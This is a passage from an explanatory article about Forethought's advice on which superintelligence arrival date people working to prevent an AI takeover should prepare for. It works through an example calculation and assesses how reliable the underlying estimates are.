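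In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in 2027 and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives in 2035. Using the first author's values, each percentage point of risk she removes is worth 0.2 × 0.21, or 0.042, if she prepares for 2027, and 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.135, if she prepares for 2035. She should prepare for 2027 only if doing so would remove more than about 3.2 times as many percentage points of risk as preparing for 2035. That may be realistic for an experienced researcher who could start immediately, but not for a student who needs three years of training.

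Forethought therefore gives different people different advice. Experienced researchers who can work directly on preventing a takeover should lean towards the early date. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it's hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively consider dates like 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if superintelligence arrives that late, and a takeover would waste their work.

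The advice to multiply seems sound, since planning only for the most likely date ignores how much a person could achieve. The estimates are much weaker. The authors call some of them "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could easily have looked best if they had made the estimates on a different day. They also disagree by a factor of about four or five on how good the future would be for the first two dates, although only the ratio between dates affects the choice. A researcher with no clear advantage in one scenario could reasonably choose work that would be useful in several and use the estimates to break ties. For example, Forethought says that people who work on urgent problems now also build a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive.
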